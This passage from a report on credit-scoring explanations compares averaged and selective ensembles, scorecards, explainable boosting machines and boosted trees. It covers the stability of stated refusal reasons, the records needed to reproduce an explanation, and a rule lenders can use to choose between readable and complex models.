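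Averaging is less effective at reducing the variation caused by new data. In the artificial-data experiment, averaging models with varied settings cut the variation in importance caused by the choice of model from 0.636 to 0.089, but cut the variation caused by the data only from 0.588 to 0.405. All the models in an average learn from the same loans, so next year's loans can still change them all in similar ways.

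An older method withholds a decision when the models' vote is too close. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained sets of neural networks and accepted a set's majority decision only if the majority was statistically significant. On the Taiwan data, sets of 20 networks gave no decision in 2.3% of cases, and no two sets gave opposite decisions in the rest. On the smaller German Credit dataset, they gave no decision in 16.5% of cases. Five networks are too few for this test, since even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. A lender could apply the same vote to tree ensembles and send the undecided cases to a loan officer, but at a rate of 2.3%, 50,000 applications would require 1,150 extra reviews.

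### Comparing reasons before a release

A lender can also use the fixed panel of past applicants that helps it detect drift to check a new model before switching to it, by comparing the letters the old and new models produce for the panel. This lets staff find changes before applicants do, though it doesn't make the explanations steadier by itself. The panel should include people near the cut-off, and enough people from small groups of borrowers to reveal a change that affects only them.

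The lender should run the whole process, from features to finished wording, because a change in attributions may disappear when features are combined, and even a small change may replace one reason with another. It should first set aside applicants whose decision changed, since they need a separate review. For the rest, it can count how many main reasons changed and how many of those changes were between reasons with nearly equal attributions.

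Changes in a new release can again be compared with those from ordinary retraining. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, the credit limit never ranked below second, so if a new release moved it to fifth, randomness in training probably wouldn't explain the change. A move from 20th to 40th would be normal for one of the unstable features in the middle of the ranking. Before seeing the results, the lender should decide how many changed reasons would stop a release.

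A lender could go further by training several equally accurate candidate models and releasing the one whose reasons differ least from the old model's. The letters would still describe the model in use, and fewer applicants would receive new advice unnecessarily. But this approach could also hide a real change in what predicts default, so the lender should keep the results for every candidate. None of the experiments described here tested this approach.

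### Records for reproducing an explanation

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, has warned that nobody can critically assess AI results that can't be reproduced, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. To reproduce one applicant's reasons years later, a validator needs:

- **The inputs:** the applicant's features exactly as the model received them, including missing values, with the credit report and the code that turned it into features.
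- **The model:** the saved file, or every file if the lender averages several models, with its version number, training settings, seed and training data.
- **The decision:** the PD, the cut-off, and any rule or loan officer's judgement that contributed to the refusal.
- **The explainer:** the method and software version, the treatment of absent features, the output scale and the background records themselves. For LIME or KernelSHAP, the record also needs the seed, the number of samples and settings such as the kernel width.
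- **The attributions:** every value from the original calculation, before the lender removed or combined any.
- **The reasons:** the rules for grouping, ranking and wording them, and the letter the applicant received.

*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* likewise advises lenders to store SHAP values next to the predictions. The values take little space, about 40 megabytes for 50,000 refusals with 100 features each, at eight bytes per value.

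The validator can then rerun each stage and compare it with the record. If the PD differs, the problem is in the features or the model. If the PD matches but the attributions don't, the explainer or its background data have changed. If the attributions match but the letter doesn't, someone has changed the rules that turn attributions into reasons.

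## Using a model that can be read directly

A lender that uses a readable model does not need a post hoc explainer. Logistic regression is the simplest option, but other readable models can capture thresholds and a few interactions, and in several comparisons their AUC is within a few thousandths of that of boosted trees. However, the reasons produced by these models can still change when the lender retrains them.

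### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a logistic regression rewritten as a table of points. The analyst divides each feature into ranges and gives each range a number called its weight of evidence (WoE). Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, use the standard formula:

WoE = ln[(g/G) / (b/B)].

Here g and b are the numbers of borrowers in the range who repaid and who defaulted, and G and B are the totals for the whole sample. Suppose 9,500 past borrowers repaid and 500 defaulted. Among those with one missed payment, 950 repaid and 100 defaulted. This range contains 10% of the borrowers who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted, so its WoE is ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69.

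The regression then finds a weight for each feature, and the lender chooses a scale. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, a range is worth (20/ln 2) × weight × WoE. With a weight of 0.8, one missed payment is worth −16 points. The full scorecard might look like this:

| Feature | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | None: +16 | One: −16 | Two or more: −32 |
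| Share of credit limits in use | Under 30%: +15 | 30% to 80%: 0 | Over 80%: −15 |
| Length of credit history | Over 10 years: +10 | 2 to 10 years: 0 | Under 2 years: −10 |

Everyone starts with 600 points, which represents 19-to-1 odds of repaying, or a PD of 5%. The lender refuses anyone with fewer than 580. An applicant with one missed payment, 85% of her limits in use and a five-year history scores 600 − 16 − 15 + 0 = 569. Her odds are about 6.5 to 1, so her PD is about 13%.

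To explain the refusal, the lender can compare her points with the average applicant's, which are about 7 for missed payments, 3 for credit use and 2 for history. She falls short by 23, 18 and 2 points, so the letter gives missed payments and credit use as the reasons. The table also shows that if she reduced her credit use to 80%, she would gain 15 points and pass with 584.

*Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* points out that a scorecard's explanation involves no approximation. However, a scorecard can't capture an interaction, such as heavy credit use mattering more after a missed payment, unless the analyst defines ranges that combine both features.

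### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A scorecard is a simple kind of generalised additive model (GAM). For default, a GAM has the form

ln[PD / (1 − PD)] = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where β₀ is a constant and each function f depends on only one of the d features. In ordinary logistic regression every f is a straight line, and in a scorecard every f is a set of steps. Other GAMs learn more flexible curves from the data. The lender can plot each curve and read off how much any applicant's income or credit use adds to her log-odds.

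The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns these curves by boosting. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes how the EBM cycles through the features. It fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve, and updates the errors. It does the same for each of the other features, then returns to the first. Training can take up to ten thousand iterations, and each step is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. At the end, the program adds up each feature's trees to get a single curve.

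An EBM can also include terms f(x₁, x₂) for selected pairs of features, and the lender can plot these terms as heat maps. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe a method for selecting the pairs called FAST, which first fits the single-feature curves, then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error. The model's contributions add up with or without pairs, so the explanation of each prediction is exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes.

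Terms for pairs of features are harder to interpret than curves for single features. Schwartz and colleagues trained an EBM on loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. Its term for loan amount and income seemed to show that high earners with small loans were more likely to default than lower earners with large ones. The separate curves for the two features went in the expected directions. The pair's term only adjusts those curves, so the model's total PD may still have been lower for the high earners. A loan officer who saw only the pair's heat map could easily be misled. Adding nine pairs improved the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaulters, by only 0.4%, so the lender could reasonably leave them out.

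### Boosted trees with one split each

A lender can also get an additive model from ordinary boosting software by limiting every tree to one split. Each tree then uses only one feature, so the lender can add up all the trees for a feature to get its curve. Suppose a model has three trees:

- Tree 1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds if the borrower has missed any payments, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds 0.4 if the borrower uses more than 80% of her credit limits, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise.
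- Tree 3 adds 0.3 if the borrower has missed at least two payments, and nothing otherwise.

Trees 1 and 3 together give the curve for missed payments, which is −0.1 for none, 0.5 for one and 0.8 for two or more. The plot is exact even if the model has a thousand trees. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, write the curve for feature j as

f_j(x_j) = Σ v_m × I(l_m ≤ x_j < u_m), summed over every leaf m of the trees that split on feature j.

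Leaf m has value v_m, and I equals 1 if the borrower's feature value lies between the leaf's limits l_m and u_m, and 0 otherwise. If trees can have two levels of splits, some leaves depend on two features, and the model has the same form as an EBM with pairs.

In a model with one split per tree, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve for the applicant minus the curve's average height. The interventional and path-dependent versions of SHAP agree if they average over the same loans, so switching between them can't change the reasons in a letter, though the lender still has to choose a comparison group.

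### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on post hoc explanations when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. Her argument has three steps:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't know when to trust it.
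2. On tabular data with meaningful features, readable models are often as accurate as complex ones once analysts have prepared the data well.
3. A complex model therefore often brings a risk of false explanations with no gain in accuracy, so high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

Rudin suggests banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, and mentions credit scoring as a possible case. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

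The first step applies well to LIME, whose linear model can give the wrong PD even for the applicant it is explaining, as in the earlier two-tree example. It applies less well to TreeSHAP, whose attributions divide up a PD exactly and aren't meant to predict anyone else's. But attributions don't show how far the PD would fall if the applicant reduced her debt, which can be read directly from a scorecard.

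Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability *necessarily* conflict, but they may still conflict in some cases. Whether they do in credit models has to be tested.

### The FICO challenge of 2018

FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran an early public test in 2018. It released data on 10,459 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their houses, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*. Entrants had to predict which borrowers would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years and explain their predictions. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) notes that FICO did not necessarily want a model that people could read as a whole, so entrants could have explained a black box instead.

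An IBM team won first place with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rules were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO scored the entries by showing data scientists the explanations and asking them to guess what the model had predicted. Correct guesses counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This scoring favours very small models. The winning rules can only sort applicants into two groups, so a lender could not use them to set interest rates or adjust its cut-off.

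A team that included Rudin won a separate award for a model more like a scorecard. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe how it divides the 23 features into ten groups, such as those about late payments. It uses points to calculate a separate PD for each group, then combines the ten results. These are some of the AUCs they reported, with each feature either divided into ranges or left in its original form:

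| Model | Features in ranges | Original features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | Not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 0.800 | 0.782 |

XGBoost had a modest lead over logistic regression on the original features. Dividing the features into ranges removed that lead, which supports Rudin's point about preparing the data. The differences in the first column are too small to show which model is best, since each model's AUC had a standard deviation of at least 0.025 across the ten test sets. About half of these borrowers defaulted, so the results may not hold for portfolios where few borrowers default.

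The team's model could also produce poor reasons. For one applicant with a 95.2% probability of default, two of the four main factors were that the average age of her accounts was 48 months or less and that it was 69 months or less. The second is always true if the first is. A lender with a readable model therefore still needs rules for combining related reasons before it writes a letter.

### Recent comparisons with boosted trees

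More recent studies mostly support Rudin's second step, provided the readable model can learn curves. On the Lending Club data, Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The EBM did slightly better than XGBoost, and ten of the 87 features gave nearly full accuracy. However, they did not tune the models extensively, and a better-tuned XGBoost might have outperformed the EBM. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar result for 24 real datasets on various subjects.

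| Comparison | Data | Readable model's AUC | Boosted trees' AUC | Trees' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club | 0.674 (EBM) | 0.669 (XGBoost) | −0.006 |
| Yang and colleagues | Taiwan credit cards | 0.772 (one split per tree) | 0.776 (XGBoost, depth 3) | 0.004 |
| Yang and colleagues | Taiwan credit cards | 0.774 (EBM) | 0.776 (XGBoost, depth 3) | 0.002 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* | 24 real datasets | 0.908 (EBM) | 0.909 (LightGBM) | 0.001 |

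*A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that random forests and boosting consistently beat logistic regression. On the Taiwan data, Kanziga and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUC of about 0.719 and XGBoost about 0.775. These results show that a poor readable model loses accuracy, but not that every readable model does. On the same dataset, though with different features and test samples, Yang and colleagues closed most of that gap with a readable model made of trees with one split each. Kanziga and colleagues describe their logistic regression as a scorecard with WoE ranges, so its low AUC is surprising and suggests that how an analyst builds a scorecard can matter more than the type of model.

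Kanziga and colleagues propose a compromise in which boosted trees correct the errors of a logistic regression. On the Taiwan data, the combined model matched XGBoost's accuracy, but by their measure the logistic regression accounted for at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of test customers. They also used the method to predict who had a bank account in East African survey data. The trees' share of the prediction exceeded 30% more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more often for people with at most primary education than for those with more, by 32 points. A lender using this method could therefore give its least readable explanations to its most disadvantaged applicants.

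### The case for keeping boosted trees

Defenders of boosted trees argue that even a small gain in accuracy reduces a lender's losses, and that regulators accept post hoc explanations if the lender has validated them. Greater accuracy can also help applicants. If a lender refuses 50,000 people a year, approving 1% of them at the same default rate would give credit to 500 more people. Bank staff are also unlikely to give up accuracy willingly. The twenty finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and saw even a transparent system as a liability without them.

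Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) give the most developed version of this argument in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They model a regulator that can see only a simple description of a lender's complex model. The regulator can either require a simple model that it fully understands or allow a complex one and set conditions on its description. They prove that requiring a simple model is inefficient if the regulator's and lender's aims are fairly close and the best model is complex enough.

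They tested this on credit bureau data with more than 500 features, training boosted trees on over 200,000 borrowers. An unconstrained lender would have approved non-minority applicants at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple model reduced this gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. When the regulator allowed boosted trees but used an explanation that focused on features related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero and the predictions remained good.

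This is strong evidence against forcing lenders to use very simple models. But the simple model in the test was a linear regression with a few key features, which is much weaker than an EBM. By Blattner and colleagues' reasoning, full transparency becomes more attractive when it reduces accuracy less, and using an EBM appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. The study also concerns what a regulator needs to know, and an explanation that helps a regulator reduce a gap in approval rates may not tell a refused applicant why the lender turned her down.

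Whether validated explanations are good enough therefore depends partly on how much predictive performance a lender would lose by using a readable model instead. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* supports using boosted trees when the portfolio justifies them, but advises lenders to choose a readable model when the loss of AUC is small. It says the loss is small for many consumer portfolios.

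### Readable models can be unstable too

A readable model removes the noise and settings of a separate explainer, but retraining can still change its reasons. Suppose a logistic regression uses the two measures of late payments from the earlier examples, over 6 and 12 months, and every borrower has the same number in both. If each late payment should add 0.8 to the log-odds, all of these versions give every applicant the same PD:

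| Version | Weight for 6 months | Weight for 12 months | Contributions for an applicant with two late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 and 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 and 1.6 |
| C | 2.0 | −1.2 | 4.0 and −2.4 |

Version C even appears to show that late payments over 12 months make default less likely. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) warns that such self-cancelling contributions can make GAMs much harder to interpret. Real features are rarely identical, but if they are nearly so, refitting the model on a new sample of loans can change the weights a lot while barely changing the predictions.

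Many readable models can fit the same data about equally well. Zhang and colleagues show this with artificial data and neural additive models, which learn a separate neural network for each feature. They trained two models that shared two features but differed in the third. All three of the first model's features directly affected the outcome, but the second model's third feature did not. Their typical prediction errors were still close, at 0.528 and 0.539. A lender that saw only the second model's smooth curves would have no reason to suspect that the model used the wrong feature.

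Terms for pairs of features add another source of instability, because part of a feature's effect can shift from its own curve into a pair's term without changing any prediction. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) makes this point about insurance models. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by repeatedly subtracting the averages from each pair's term and adding them to the single-feature curves, so that the pair's term contains only the interaction.

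The training method also affects how similar features share an effect. A penalty on squared weights favours sharing it equally in the example above, because 0.4² + 0.4² is less than 0.8² + 0². A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the same for versions A and B, so it is less likely to settle the choice. An EBM's small steps should also share the effect between similar features, while ordinary boosting with one split per tree picks whichever feature fits slightly better at each step. Siems and colleagues propose penalising correlation between the features' curves. In their experiments, this made feature importances less variable without greatly reducing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues object that curves with no correlation can still depend on each other in other ways, and that choosing between two identical features remains arbitrary.

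A readable model won't necessarily give a lender more stable explanations. In the freight study described earlier, a linear model had the most stable ranking across all features, but tree ensembles had the most stable top five features.

### A rule for choosing

A lender can decide between the two routes by testing both:

1. **Measure the accuracy gap.** The lender should tune a readable model as carefully as the ensemble and compare them on later loans, at the cut-off it will use. If the ensemble's lead is no larger than the differences caused by retraining, it should choose the readable model. On the Taiwan data, for example, XGBoost's lead over the EBM was smaller than the variation between seeds in the earlier study of 100 credit card models.
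2. **Weigh the gap against the stakes.** If the lead is real, the lender should estimate how many defaults it would prevent and how many more people it could approve, then subtract the cost of validating the explanations. It should demand a larger benefit when the model refuses individuals than when it only helps staff decide which accounts to review.
3. **Compare the stability of the reasons.** The lender should retrain both models on new samples of loans and count how many applicants' stated reasons change. For refusals, it should choose the ensemble only if its reasons stay the same when the explainer is rerun, and change about as rarely as the readable model's after retraining. If the readable model is less stable, the lender should first try combining its correlated features.

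If the ensemble is clearly more accurate but the explanations for its predictions keep changing, the lender can use it to choose accounts for review and use the readable model to decide which applications to refuse.
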